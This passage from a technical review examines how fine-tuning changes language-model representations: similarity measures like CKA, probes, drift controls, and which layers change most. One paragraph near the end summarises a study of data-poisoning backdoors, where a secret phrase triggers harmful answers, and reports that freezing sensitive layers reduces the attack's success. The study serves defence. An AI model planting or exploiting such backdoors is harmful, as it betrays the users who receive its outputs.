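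The third row covers fine-tuning itself, using 100 copies of one pretrained BERT that were fine-tuned with different random seeds to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They did about equally well on ordinary test sentences. On pairs in which the second sentence reuses words from the first but doesn't follow from it, their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. All three scores tracked these differences moderately well, even though the researchers computed them on ordinary sentences. So some of what looks like seed noise is a real difference in function, and a measure that ignored differences between seeds would miss it. In the last two rows, the models also differed in accuracy, but none of the scores helped much in identifying which ones did.

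A later benchmark, *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), covers far more measures, running 24 through six tests on image, graph and language networks. The language networks were BERT, ALBERT and SmolLM2-1.7B, all fine-tuned to classify sentiment or to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Two tests check whether a measure's scores track differences in accuracy or in individual predictions between models that differ only in random seed. Three others use groups of models trained differently: on partly random labels, on text with an artificial clue to the label, or on altered text. A good measure should rate models within a group as more alike than models from different groups. The last test checks whether similarity falls as layers get further apart.

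No measure was best overall. Across all the tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs, while Procrustes distance was consistently in the top half. CKA is therefore a reasonable default for language models, despite its poor sensitivity to deleted components. It still works poorly for some purposes. With BERT fine-tuned on sentiment, CKA correlated at 0.48 with differences in the models' predictions but at −0.06 with differences in their accuracy. CKA scored 0.38 out of 1 at separating models by how much they had learned to rely on the artificial clue, while the best measures, all based on nearest neighbours, scored 0.64.

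Preprocessing mattered about as much as the choice of formula. Klabunde and colleagues used Procrustes distance to separate the same BERT models by how random their training labels were. It scored 0.49 when they first scaled every matrix to the same overall size and 0.86 when they didn't. Except when comparing layers, they tested only the last hidden layer, so their results don't establish how well the measures detect differences between models in middle layers.

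### Moving CKA without changing behaviour

CKA can also fall sharply when little of importance has changed. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out one way this happens. Take a centred cloud, leave some of its points where they are, and push the others a distance c in one fixed direction. As c grows, the linear CKA between the old cloud and the new one approaches

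ρ/(1−ρ) × ‖m‖² / (average of ‖x‖²) × √D

where ρ is the share of points that stay put, m is the average of those points, and D is the participation ratio of the original cloud. Suppose half the points stay put, ‖m‖² is 5% of the average squared length, and D is 20. The limit is then 1 × 0.05 × 4.47 = 0.22.

High-variance directions dominate CKA, so it can fail to reflect a lost distinction, and it can also fall when the next layer's computation hasn't changed. If some points move far enough in one direction, nearly all the variance lies along that direction and CKA falls. Even one point among thousands can cause this. But if the next layer's weights are orthogonal to that direction, the layer computes exactly what it did before, although the rescaling between layers complicates this in a transformer.

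Davari and colleagues took a small image classifier's last-layer representations of 10,000 photographs and shifted one class in a direction that left the boundaries between classes intact. The CKA similarity between the old and new representations fell almost to 0, though a single linear classifier could still label both with over 90% accuracy.

They then trained the network to have whatever CKA values they chose. One part of the loss kept the network's outputs close to the original outputs, and the other pulled the CKA between every pair of layers towards a target. The original network had 85.9% accuracy, compared with 85.5% for a version whose layers all looked alike under CKA and 85.4% for one whose layers looked as different as possible. Other versions had CKA values that, plotted as a heat map, formed a Christmas tree, a carrot and a goblin, with accuracies between 85.3% and 85.7%. In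 the version whose layers all looked alike, part of one class had moved far away from everything else, which is the change the theorem describes, although the loss did not specify it.

High CKA scores can also mislead. Davari and colleagues compared a network trained normally, one trained on random labels and one left untrained. The networks' early layers had fairly high CKA with one another, but their filters looked very different and linear probes trained on their features differed in accuracy.

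All this evidence comes from image networks, and ordinary fine-tuning has no CKA term in its loss. Davari and colleagues say that they do not mean to cast doubt on CKA, and that some of these transformations may never occur in many applications. But transformers have a few coordinates with extreme values, so a fine-tuning run that changed one of them could plausibly lower CKA substantially while altering little else.

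Two less contrived changes have a similar effect. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that two networks can compute the same function while their linear CKA tends to zero, because one of them holds many duplicates of some features and each duplicate adds to its feature's share of the variance. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives how far CKA falls when one of two otherwise identical representations contains strong, irrelevant noise. For k-dimensional representations of P inputs, it falls to the order of √(k/P) or below, which is about 0.1 for ten dimensions and a thousand inputs.

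### Why equal function allows different representations

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) analyses the more general fact behind these examples in the simplest network that has a hidden layer. The network turns an input x into a hidden vector h = W₁x and then into an output W₂h. As with the rotations and stretches described earlier, any invertible linear change to h leaves the output the same if W₂ changes to compensate. When some input directions are irrelevant to the task, they can also contribute almost anything to h, provided W₂ cancels or ignores that contribution.

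Braun and colleagues showed how much a network's hidden vectors can vary while it still solves the same task. In their example, the network places items in a hierarchy. They picked a solution whose hidden vectors trace the shape of an elephant. It solves the task perfectly, but the similarities between its hidden vectors are unrelated to the hierarchy.

The freedom mostly disappears if the weights must also be as small as possible. For example, if a network with one input, one hidden unit and one output has to multiply its input by 9, its two weights a and b can be any pair with ab = 9, and the hidden value can be arbitrarily large or small. But a² + b² is smallest when a = b = 3 (or both are −3), which fixes the size of the hidden value. In larger networks, the same balancing happens along every direction the task uses. The training data then determine all the dot products between hidden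 vectors, and only a rotation or reflection remains free. Requiring small hidden vectors and small output weights also fixes the dot products, though at somewhat different values.

There may be practical reasons for a network's representations to reflect its task. Braun and colleagues found that linear networks must use such representations to be robust to noise in their weights, but not to be robust to noise in their inputs or to generalise well. Their simulations suggest the same for nonlinear networks.

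If W₂ changes while W₁ stays fixed, the function also changes, but every similarity score for the hidden layer remains perfect. So neither a high nor a low similarity score for a layer is enough to establish whether fine-tuning has changed the model's behaviour. The theorems concern what is possible, however. Fine-tuning starts from one particular solution and usually stays near it, so it is much less likely than training from scratch to produce an extreme mismatch between representation and function.

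### Too few inputs

The inflation of CKA when inputs are few relative to dimensions can be severe. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, quote an approximation for the score of two unrelated random matrices. When both have n inputs and p dimensions, it simplifies to

CKA ≈ p / (p + n + 1)

For 4,096 dimensions, this gives 0.93 with 300 inputs, 0.80 with 1,000 and 0.29 with 10,000. The scores are inflated because each input's dot product with itself is large in both tables and always counts as agreement. When there are many dimensions relative to the number of inputs, these entries outweigh the rest. Real representations are affected for the same reason, but less, because their variance is concentrated in fewer directions than that of random ones.

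Murphy and colleagues checked this by comparing a fixed random matrix of 1,024 inputs by 1,024 dimensions with other random matrices of 10 to 250,000 dimensions. The ordinary score rose steadily as the number of dimensions increased (from about 0.07 to about 0.71, by the approximation), while the debiased score stayed near zero.

They then compared two image networks with brain recordings of people looking at the same pictures. Shuffling the recordings, so that each picture was paired with the response to another, should destroy any real correspondence, but it barely changed ordinary CKA. Debiased CKA was zero for the shuffled data and slightly positive for the correctly paired fMRI scans. For the magnetic recordings, debiased CKA showed no alignment even with the correct pairing, which ordinary CKA would have hidden.

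A base model and its fine-tuned version have the same number of dimensions, so the bias predictably makes them look more alike and hides drift. The bias may also vary between layers, because layers differ in how widely their representations spread. That could create an apparent pattern across depth that is unrelated to training.

Some measures need more inputs than others. For image models, *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) reports that linear CKA settled at about 10,000 images, while a version that emphasises nearby points needed 30,000. Using only some of a layer's units causes the opposite problem, making representations look less similar than they are. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) gives an example in which two populations of units have a true CKA of 1, but an estimate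 based on a few units from each can be arbitrarily low if it corrects only for the limited number of inputs. Researchers can record every unit of a language model, so this problem arises only if they choose to analyse a subset.

### A placebo for drift

Even accurately measured drift may have nothing to do with the task. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*, Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026) addressed this with a control similar to a placebo in a drug trial. They studied prompt adaptation, which changes only the context and leaves the model's weights frozen, so the results bear on fine-tuning by analogy.

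The researchers adapted Gemma 2 2B-IT, a small instruction-following model from Google, to label online comments with any of five categories, such as insult or threat. They used three methods. GEPA, an automatic prompt optimiser, rewrites the instruction. Prompt tuning adds learned vectors to the input, as if they were extra tokens. Prefix tuning adds learned vectors to the attention computation in every layer. With the original instruction, the model scored 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1 that ignores the order of labels. With the largest training set, GEPA raised this to 0.66, prompt tuning to 0.80 and prefix tuning to 0.81.

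The placebo, a prompt padded to matching length but not optimised for the task, made the model's answers worse. Aleksandrov and colleagues then measured how far each condition moved the vector at the prompt's last token from its position under the original instruction.

Several changes that might be taken as signs of a learned skill also appeared under padding. At layer 6, a single shift common to all inputs accounted for 95% of the squared displacement under padding, against 96% to 98% under the three real adaptations. By layer 18, that share had fallen to 48% under padding and to between 57% and 68% under the adaptations. With the common shift subtracted, the effective rank at layer 18 was 500 under padding and between 476 and 573 under the adaptations. Linear probes trained on the original states did worse on both the padded and the adapted states.

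The paper's conclusion lists distance among the signs that padding reproduced, but its own figures for layer 18 show that padding moved the vectors less than any of the adaptations did. The average cosine with the original vectors, after centring, was 0.85 under padding, 0.70 under GEPA, 0.47 under prompt tuning and 0.16 under prefix tuning. So a large displacement might still be evidence of adaptation. The padding placebo does establish that the shape of the displacement (a big common shift plus a remainder spread over hundreds of directions) is no evidence of a useful change. It also shows that distance need not track performance, since padding moved the vectors least and was the only condition that made performance worse.

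To find which part of the drift mattered, the researchers took its most conspicuous part, the average displacement, and added it to the model's state while the model ran with the original instruction. This recovered about 2% of the improvement from prefix tuning, the same as adding a random vector of the same length. Adding the displacement at every token of the answer recovered about 9%, so it did very little by itself.

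Displacements specific to each input worked far better. The researchers took the difference between two adapted versions' states for a single comment and added it to one version's state at layer 20. This moved the next-token probabilities most of the way to the other version's, closing 92% of the gap between GEPA and prompt tuning and 83% of the gap between GEPA and prefix tuning. This is a modest result, because the addition simply replaces one version's state with the other's at a late layer, after which little computation remains that could change the output.

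A harder test used only the original instruction. The researchers trained a linear map with a constant term to predict, from the model's current state, how the adaptation would have shifted that state. Adding the predicted shift during generation recovered 89% of the gain from prompt tuning and 79% of the gain from prefix tuning. When they instead added the same correction for every input, the score fell below that of the unadapted model. The useful part of the drift was therefore the part that varied between inputs, which averaging removes.

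The same study found that usage statistics, like drift, were a poor guide to which parts mattered in mixture-of-experts models, where each token passes through only a few of many subnetworks, or experts. In Qwen3-30B, removing the less-used half of the experts in each layer left one prompt-tuned version unable to produce any readable answers. Keeping just three rarely used experts restored its score to 0.80, compared with 0.82 for the intact model.

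### The limits of probes

Probes can mislead too, even though they test for a property that people can name. A model may make little use of a property that a probe can read, as the studies of word order and negation showed. The model in the comment-labelling experiment also made poor use of information it contained. With the original instruction and no adaptation, a probe at layer 18 recovered the labels with a score of 0.79, but the model's own answers scored only 0.61.

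A probe's failure is also ambiguous, since adaptation may have erased the labels or only moved them to directions the probe doesn't use. Probes trained on the original states scored between 0.77 and 0.83 on those states, and between 0.16 and 0.73 on adapted ones. After Aleksandrov and colleagues retrained the probes on the adapted states, the scores were back between 0.74 and 0.80, so the labels had only moved.

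A different risk with a more powerful probe is that it may compute the property itself. Suppose a representation stores two yes-or-no facts in two coordinates, and the property of interest is whether the facts differ. A linear probe can't detect this, just as it couldn't separate inputs 1 and 2 from inputs 3 and 4 in the four-point example, but a probe with a hidden layer learns it easily. Its success is no evidence that the model ever compares the two facts, because the probe does the comparison. In the extreme case, a probe as capable as a language model could recover any property of a sentence from a representation that only lists the sentence's words.

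Linear probes are less prone to memorising labels than more complex probes, but they can still do it. If the vectors identify each word, a linear probe can memorise the part of speech of every common word. One check is to give each word an arbitrary label and train the same probe on those labels. If it does nearly as well, its success on the real labels reflects what it can memorise. Another check is to test the probe on words absent from its training data.

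Even a sound probe result may not hold on other data. Ding and colleagues found that models whose representations give similar probe accuracy often perform very differently on unusual inputs.

### Controls for a study of drift

The fine-tuning equivalent of a padded prompt is a second training run in which the model cannot learn the task. One could train the same base model on the same prompts for the same number of steps, but with the answers shuffled among the prompts. Any geometric change that also appears in this run comes from further training in general or from the format of the data. This control is more useful if it moves the representations about as far as the real training does, a condition that padding did not meet.

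A seed baseline is the distance between several copies of one base model fine-tuned with different random seeds. A difference between two training methods means little if it is no larger than the difference between two runs of one method. Ding and colleagues used two models pretrained from different starts as their baseline, which is too lenient here because fine-tuned copies of one model begin much closer together. Seeds can also change what a model does on unusual inputs, so the runs should be compared on behaviour as well as geometry. For CKA, shuffling the rows of one matrix gives a further baseline, because any score that remains after shuffling is bias.

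Using several measures helps if they ignore different things, because disagreement between them can show what kind of change occurred. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that two models can rank all distances between inputs in the same order, and so agree on every nearest neighbour, yet fail a test based on CKA because one model's distances are a distorted version of the other's. A researcher who finds this pattern knows that the sizes of the similarities changed but their order didn't. Comparing CKA with Procrustes distance can similarly show whether a change is confined to low-variance directions.

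None of these controls shows that a change in geometry affects what the model does. Testing that requires changing the activations and observing the output. For example, researchers can copy the fine-tuned model's activations into the base model for the same input, or remove a direction that fine-tuning introduced. The intervention needs its own control, usually a random change of the same size at the same layer. The choice of layer also matters, because copying activations near the end of the network is close to copying the output itself.

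## Which layers change most

Fine-tuning usually changes a model's representations most in the layers nearest the output. Much of the early evidence came from BERT, and developers have used it to justify freezing the lower layers or training them more slowly. Later work found the same pattern in larger models and suggests that part of it comes from how training distributes updates across layers. This work also suggests that the layers that change most are often not the most useful to train.

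### Early evidence from BERT

Merchant and colleagues fine-tuned the 12-layer BERT separately on three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, finding the answer to a question in a passage, and dependency parsing, which identifies the word that each word in a sentence grammatically depends on. They examined the effects with probes and RSA, and by freezing or removing layers.

The probes were small networks rather than linear classifiers, and they tested for eight linguistic properties, from parts of speech to whether two phrases refer to the same thing. Across the three fine-tuning tasks, 23 of the 24 scores moved by less than 3 points. Fine-tuning on parsing raised the remaining score, for labelling types of phrase, by over 4 points. A second kind of probe tested for a linear map under which distances between word vectors match distances between words in the sentence's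 parse tree. Fine-tuning on parsing improved this probe's scores from about layer 5 upward. The other two tasks lowered them slightly, mainly in the last layer.

Merchant and colleagues also used RSA to compare each layer with its base version, based on the cosines between the representations of 5,000 tokens. They pretrained BERT from scratch three times and averaged the results so that their findings wouldn't depend on a single network. On Wikipedia sentences, the lowest layers hardly changed for any task. The model fine-tuned to classify sentence pairs had a similarity of 0.84 to its base at the second-to-last layer. The question-answering model stayed close to its base through layer 7 and then diverged sharply, while the parsing model began to diverge at layer 4 or 5.

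The upper layers changed much more when the test inputs resembled the fine-tuning data. Representations changed about as much for unseen examples from the same dataset as for the training examples, so memorising particular examples does not explain this.

To test whether a task needs these changes, which RSA can't show, Merchant and colleagues froze the embeddings and a growing number of layers from the bottom up, then fine-tuned the rest. Accuracy on sentence pairs held up until the freezing reached the last two layers. Question answering got noticeably worse once three or fewer layers could change, and parsing got worse with fewer layers frozen. They also cut off the top of the network and fine-tuned what remained. Three layers were nearly enough for sentence pairs and five for question answering, which suggests that most examples in those datasets need fairly little processing.

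All three methods showed most of the change in the upper layers, and it extended furthest down for parsing. Merchant and colleagues noted one possible explanation, that gradients shrink as they pass down the network, so the layers closest to the loss change most. They did not test how much of the pattern this explained, but it could not explain all of it, since the three tasks changed the same network to different depths.

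### The depth profile in 15 models

Billa tested this explanation in a preprint of April 2026, which reports 240 fine-tuning runs on 15 models with 125 million to 6.9 billion weights. Most were transformers, including both BERT-like models and models that predict the next token. The others were Mamba and RWKV, which keep a running summary of the text instead of using attention. All the fine-tuning used Wikipedia sentences. Some runs continued the model's pretraining task or used a variant in which the model fills in missing spans of text. Others used objectives such as SimCSE and Barlow Twins, which directly train the model to produce similar sentence vectors for two versions of the same sentence.

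For each run, Billa measured Procrustes distance and CKA between the base and fine-tuned models at seven depths, from 10% of the way up the network to the last layer. A straight line fitted to the seven distances has a positive slope if change increases toward the output. The slope was positive in 189 of 190 runs under ordinary training and almost flat (−0.03) in the other.

The figure of 189 out of 190 covers only the nine smallest models, which have up to about 350 million weights. Billa trained the six larger models in 12 further ordinary runs, and the slope was positive in all of them. Billa froze the bottom half of the network in 38 of the 190 runs and lowered the learning rate by 5% with each layer down in another 38, so these 76 runs favoured the upper layers by design. The slope was positive in 113 of the other 114.

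A positive slope also doesn't mean that the last layer changed most. In 8 of the 20 ordinary runs with Pythia-160m, a small next-token model, an earlier layer changed more than the last. Under SimCSE with the default settings, for example, Procrustes distance rose from 0.13 at the lowest depth to 1.18 at 40% depth, then fell to 0.57 at the last layer. For Pythia, the preprint's tables don't support its description of the profiles as rising steadily or nearly so.

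How concentrated the change was depended mainly on the architecture. The last layer accounted for 41% of the total CKA change across the seven depths in BERT, 47% in Pythia, 98% in GPT-2 and practically all of it in OPT-125m, another next-token model. CKA exaggerates this concentration because it barely registers small changes. When Billa trained OPT to predict the next token, the last layer accounted for 56% of the total change measured by Procrustes distance.

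In eight of the nine small models, the slope also tended to be steeper when the new objective differed more from pretraining, though Billa compared only four or five objectives per model. He estimated the difference before training by comparing the gradients that the two objectives send into the last layer.

This is a single-author preprint. Each profile uses only 290 test inputs, and with so few, small-sample bias will make CKA understate the drift. None of the runs used instructions or reinforcement learning.

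### Equalizing the updates

Training computes the loss at the output and passes its gradient backward through the layers. If the last layers receive the largest updates for that reason alone, a rising profile reflects the mechanics of training and tells a researcher little about what the layers do. Billa's control, called equal-step, makes every layer's weights move by the same proportion. It works as follows:

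1. Group the weights by layer, with the embeddings and any other leftover weights in one extra group.
2. Save a copy of the weights and let the optimizer take its normal step.
3. For each group, divide the size of the update by the size of the saved weights, using the Frobenius norm for both.
4. Stretch or shrink the update, keeping its direction, until this ratio is exactly 0.001.
5. Continue from the adjusted weights and repeat after every step.

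If a layer's weights have norm 50, its update must have norm 0.05, whether the optimizer's original update had norm 0.5 or 0.005. If a slope disappears under this control, it probably came from unequal updates; otherwise, it needs another explanation.

Billa applied the control to five small transformers, some with sequential blocks and others with parallel blocks. In a sequential block, attention runs first and the second part of the layer works on its result. In a parallel block, both parts read the same vector and the layer adds their outputs. The table gives the slope of Procrustes distance with equalized updates, with the ordinary slope in brackets.

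| Model | Block | Word prediction | Missing spans | SimCSE | Barlow Twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Sequential | 0.238 (0.265) | 0.239 (0.234) | 0.668 (0.546) | 0.666 (0.639) |
| OPT-125m | Sequential | 0.296 (0.208) | 0.385 (0.187) | −0.233 (0.332) | 0.348 (0.304) |
| GPT-2 medium | Sequential | 0.605 (0.513) | 0.595 (0.438) | −0.006 (0.849) | 0.384 (0.648) |
| Pythia-160m | Parallel | −0.000 (0.131) | 0.018 (0.179) | −0.106 (0.418) | −0.236 (0.283) |
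| CodeGen-350M | Parallel | 0.160 (0.272) | 0.162 (0.314) | −0.146 (0.397) | −0.159 (0.278) |

With sequential blocks, the slope stayed positive in 10 of 12 cases and was often steeper than before. With parallel blocks, it stayed positive in 3 of 8. Billa counts only two positive slopes among these eight, both for CodeGen, and leaves out Pythia's 0.018. But Billa also counts seven positive slopes out of eight for the two text-prediction objectives in the four next-token models, which is correct only if it includes the 0.018. The discrepancy matters little in practice. The slopes from three ordinary runs of the same model and objective had a standard deviation of 0.025, so 0.018 is hard to distinguish from zero.

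The difference between the designs did not persist in larger models. On next-token prediction with equalized updates, the slope was 0.099 for the sequential OPT-1.3B and 0.265 for the parallel Pythia-1.4B, the reverse of the order in their smaller versions. These are single runs, but they make it unlikely that block design alone determines whether the slope remains. The five small models also differ in pretraining data and tokenizers.

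The negative slopes are hard to interpret. SimCSE and Barlow Twins send almost no gradient to the lower layers of next-token models, so the control magnifies tiny updates that are mostly noise. Billa chose the ratio of 0.001 to produce about as much total change as ordinary training, but it produced much more in the full results. For OPT-125m trained with SimCSE, the distance at the lowest depth was 0.009 under ordinary training and 1.19 under the control. Since Procrustes distance can't exceed 1.41, the profile had almost no room to rise.

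The positive slopes are also ambiguous. A layer's representation includes what the layers below it contributed, so changes can accumulate from lower to upper layers even if every layer's weights change by the same proportion. A slope that remains under the control could come from this accumulation rather than from upper layers being more specialised. The control does show that the profile rises in several models even without unequal updates, but it can't establish how much of the ordinary profile unequal updates cause.

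### Instruction tuning in larger models

Instruction tuning is SFT on many tasks phrased as requests. The evidence on where it changes a model comes from models with billions of weights. In *Layer by Layer*, Zhao, Ziser and Cohen (2024) trained Llama 2 7B on a mixture of over 60 language tasks and also trained a specialist model for each task. They used CKA to compare the models' representations at each of the 32 layers.

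The specialist models stayed close to the base model in the early layers and generally diverged from it in the later ones. As with BERT, the amount of change depended on the task. Translation and summarisation required much more change than sentiment analysis and paraphrase detection, which required little.

In layers 1 to 9, the model trained on the mixture was less similar to the specialists than the base model was for many tasks. Zhao, Ziser and Cohen interpreted this as a sign of general representations that the tasks share. In layers 10 to 15, the model became very similar to all the specialists, and it stayed fairly similar in the later layers. They concluded that the model switches from general to task-specific processing in the middle layers. This is compatible with larger drift in the top layers, because similarity to a specialist is a different measure from distance from the base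 model. The study covered one model and only LoRA training, and the middle layers did not form a distinct group on seven tasks that the researchers had left out of the mixture.

Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured drift from the base model by comparing published checkpoints from before and after SFT for Mistral-7B and for OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In the largest model, CKA stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 and fell to about 0.94 at the last layer. The average representation moved by less than 1 unit in most layers and by over 12 in the last few. Vectors are much larger near the output, which explains some of that jump but not the fall in CKA, because scale doesn't affect CKA.

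The attention weights also changed most in the upper layers, but Zhao, Gong and colleagues got better results by training the middle ones. With LoRA on the middle layers only, OLMo 2 7B solved 37.5% of a set of grade-school mathematics problems, compared with 28% for LoRA on every layer. Training only the bottom or top fifth of the network did worse. The advantage over training every layer is surprising, because LoRA on every layer can adjust the middle ones too. It may depend on the training settings or on how easily the extra layers overfit. The poor result for the top fifth is more relevant to the depth profile, because ordinary SFT changes the representations most there.

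In a much larger study, *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) trained 1,070 models from 12 base models of roughly 7 to 9 billion weights, using ten datasets of instructions, code, mathematics and other tasks. Weights changed more in layers closer to the output, but the size of a layer's weight change correlated most strongly with the gain in benchmark accuracy about 60% of the way from input to output.

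This correlation doesn't prove that changing the middle layers caused the gains. Harada and colleagues also found that fine-tuning helped more when the base model already predicted the training text well, so such text might produce both larger gains and larger changes in the middle layers. Still, the correlation fits the mathematics experiment, in which Zhao, Gong and colleagues controlled which layers could change.

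### Finding sensitive layers before fine-tuning

In *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025) proposed using CKA within a single model to find out, before training, which layers matter. For each layer, they averaged its CKA with a few neighbours on either side. A low average means that the representation changes quickly at that layer. In Llama 2 7B Chat, this happened between layers 8 and 14 on all five datasets they tried, with little change from one layer to the next beyond layer 15.

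The researchers then fine-tuned the model and tested which layers it relied on by restoring a small group of adjacent layers to their weights from before fine-tuning and measuring how much the loss on test examples rose. The layers that mattered were much the same whichever dataset they used for training. Across five chat models and five datasets, the rank correlation between a layer's average CKA with its neighbours and the loss after replacement ranged from −0.51 to −0.97. Restoring the old weights usually did the most damage where, before fine-tuning, the representation changed most from one layer to the next.

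For the original pretrained Llama 2 7B, the correlation was weak, between −0.31 and 0.15. The method therefore seems to work on models that are already instruction-tuned, but the evidence doesn't extend to models that have only been pretrained.

The replacement test measures how much the finished model depends on the changes to its layers, not how large those changes are, although Liu and colleagues describe the sensitive layers as those that fine-tuning modifies most. Layers also adapt to one another, as Yosinski and colleagues found in image networks, so replacing a middle group can damage the model by giving every later layer unfamiliar input. This helps explain how the sensitive layers can be in the middle of a network even when its representations change most at the top.

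Two further experiments tested whether the prediction is useful. In the first, training only the five layers with the lowest average CKA reduced the loss faster than training the five with the highest, and came close to training the whole of Llama 2 7B Chat. The second tested a defence against backdoors, in which an attacker adds examples to the training data so that a secret phrase makes the model produce harmful answers. After ordinary fine-tuning on such data, the attack succeeded 35% of the time. Freezing the five least sensitive layers lowered this to 17.7%, and freezing the five most sensitive lowered it to 9%. Two other models showed the same order. The drawback of freezing the most sensitive layers is that they also learn legitimate tasks fastest.

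### What this means for freezing lower layers

Freezing the embeddings and the lowest layers keeps their representations the same for every input. It also saves computation, because backpropagation can stop at the lowest trainable layer. For some tasks, such as sentence-pair tasks with BERT, freezing reduces accuracy only slightly, but measuring how much each layer changes during fine-tuning isn't enough to identify those tasks.

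One reason is that a small change in a lower layer can still be necessary. Billa tested this by making layers trainable from the top down until the loss came within 5% of the loss from full fine-tuning. BERT needed its top 6 of 12 layers for masked-word prediction, and Mamba needed only its top 2 of 24 for next-token prediction. With SimCSE, both models needed every layer, even though it moved BERT's last-layer representations more than six times as far as those at the lowest depth measured. The 5% margin is strict for SimCSE because its loss gets close to zero. Even so, across the six combinations of model and objective, Billa's measure of how far an objective departs from pretraining barely predicted how many layers were needed.

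A large change in an upper layer is also a poor reason to train only that layer. Billa also compared LoRA matrices on the layers that had changed most with matrices on randomly chosen layers, keeping the number of trainable weights the same. Targeting the most changed layers did better on all three objectives for Mamba, averaged over two seeds, but on only one of three for BERT. Spreading the same number of weights over every layer matched or beat both alternatives in all six cases. Developers who want to freeze part of a model therefore have to compare a frozen run with a full one on the task. They also have to check the abilities they want to keep, because trainable upper layers can stop using information that the frozen layers still supply.

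## What happens to clusters, directions and dimensionality

The distance each layer's representations move during fine-tuning does not determine how their arrangement changes. Fine-tuning could keep groups of similar inputs together while spreading the representations along new directions, or it could break up the groups without changing the overall spread. Researchers have mostly studied clusters, directions and dimensionality separately, on different models and inputs.

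### Clusters

Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, mapped the regions that inputs with each label occupy. Their method, DirectProbe, groups labelled points into clusters so that each cluster has only one label and no two clusters' convex hulls overlap. A convex hull is the smallest region without dents that contains all of a cluster's points. Suppose that in the four-point example inputs 1 and 2 have one label and inputs 3 and 4 another. The line joining 1 and 2 crosses the line joining 3 and 4, so DirectProbe has to split one of the pairs, which gives three clusters.

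If every label has just one cluster, flat boundaries can separate all the labels. If there are more clusters than labels, some labels are scattered among the others. The distance between two clusters is the width of the widest empty band that fits between them.

Zhou and Srikumar fine-tuned five sizes of BERT, from 4.4 million to 110 million weights, on five tasks. Three tasks were to label parts of speech, grammatical relations and types of question, and the other two concerned the meanings of prepositions. In the smallest model, the words for the part-of-speech task formed 3,936 clusters before fine-tuning and 20 afterwards, for 17 labels. The questions went from 399 clusters to 51, for 50 labels. But the number of clusters is a poor guide to accuracy. After fine-tuning, the accuracy of a small neural network trained on the frozen vectors rose by less than 1 percentage point on parts of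 speech but by 16 points on questions.

Before fine-tuning, each label already had a single cluster in BERT-base, the largest model tested, on four of the five tasks. Fine-tuning still pushed the clusters further apart. Zhou and Srikumar found this surprising because a classifier could already separate the labels. But the usual classification loss keeps falling as the correct label's score rises further above the others, so widening existing gaps can still reduce the loss.

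They proposed that wider gaps improve accuracy because more of the possible boundaries fit inside them. To test this, they fine-tuned BERT-base on different tasks and measured the gaps between the 40 labels of a task that classifies prepositions by function. A closely related task classifies the role of the phrase in its sentence, while part-of-speech tagging rewards the model for treating prepositions alike.

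| Fine-tuned on | Labels whose nearest neighbour moved away | Labels whose nearest neighbour moved closer | Average change in distance | Accuracy on preposition function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | – | 87.8% |
| Preposition function | 40 | 0 | +5.29 | 89.6% |
| Preposition role | 27 | 13 | +1.02 | 88.5% |
| Part of speech | 0 | 40 | −1.68 | 83.2% |

Accuracy rose and fell with the gaps between labels, as predicted, although three training runs can't show that the gaps were the cause. The labels remained separable on the training data even after fine-tuning on part-of-speech tagging had moved them closer together. Fine-tuning can therefore make a distinction harder to detect in new examples without merging the groups.

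Zhou and Srikumar also concluded that fine-tuning largely preserves the clusters' relative positions. For each layer, they correlated the distances between all pairs of labels before fine-tuning with the same distances afterward. The correlation stayed above 0.5 even in the upper layers of BERT-base. This rules out an arbitrary rearrangement, but "largely" overstates this, since at a correlation of 0.5 the old distances account for only a quarter of the variation in the new ones. The comparison also doesn't measure how points are arranged within each cluster.

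Fine-tuning lowered accuracy in one of the 25 combinations of model and task. BERT-small, with 29 million weights, fell from 86.3% to 85.1% on preposition function. The training and test data also diverged most in this case. Zhou and Srikumar measured the distances between labels separately on each set, and the correlation between the two sets of distances fell from 0.82 to 0.44. They suggested that keeping the training and test data aligned might help ensure that fine-tuning is beneficial, but said this needed further study.

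Their other results offer little support for that idea. The correlation between training and test data fell wherever they could compare it before and after fine-tuning, but accuracy usually rose. For BERT-base on preposition role, the correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.52, while accuracy rose by almost 7 points. The exception amounts to about five of 457 test prepositions, and the averages come from repeated runs that retrained only the classifier on top of the frozen vectors.

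### Directions

A cloud of vectors is isotropic if it spreads evenly in all directions. Transformer representations are usually far from isotropic and often lie in a narrow cone, so even unrelated words have high cosine similarity. Removing the directions in which the cloud is most stretched often improves a pretrained model's vectors, so one might expect fine-tuning to work by making them more isotropic.

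Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021), in *How Does Fine-tuning Affect the Geometry of Embedding Space*, tested this on the base-size versions of BERT and RoBERTa. They fine-tuned both to rate how similar two sentences are in meaning, using the cosine between the sentences' average vectors as the rating. Their measure of isotropy first computes, for each principal direction u of the cloud,

F(u) = sum over all vectors w of exp(u·w)

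and then divides the smallest F by the largest. A score of 1 means an even spread. For the four base points used earlier, F is e³ + e⁻³ + 2 = 22.1 along the first axis and e + e⁻¹ + 2 = 5.1 along the second, so the score is 0.23. The exponential makes the score very sensitive to the size of the vectors. Doubling all four points leaves their shape the same but lowers the score to 0.023.

Fine-tuning raised BERT's score from 0.00001 to 0.004 and RoBERTa's from 0.000003 to 0.0003. Both models' vectors were still extremely uneven, although the models' ratings had improved greatly. Rajaee and Pilehvar then removed directions from the vectors and measured how well the ratings still matched people's. The table gives rank correlations multiplied by 100.

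| Directions removed, of 768 | BERT before | BERT after | RoBERTa before | RoBERTa after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 84.4 | 34.0 | 81.1 |
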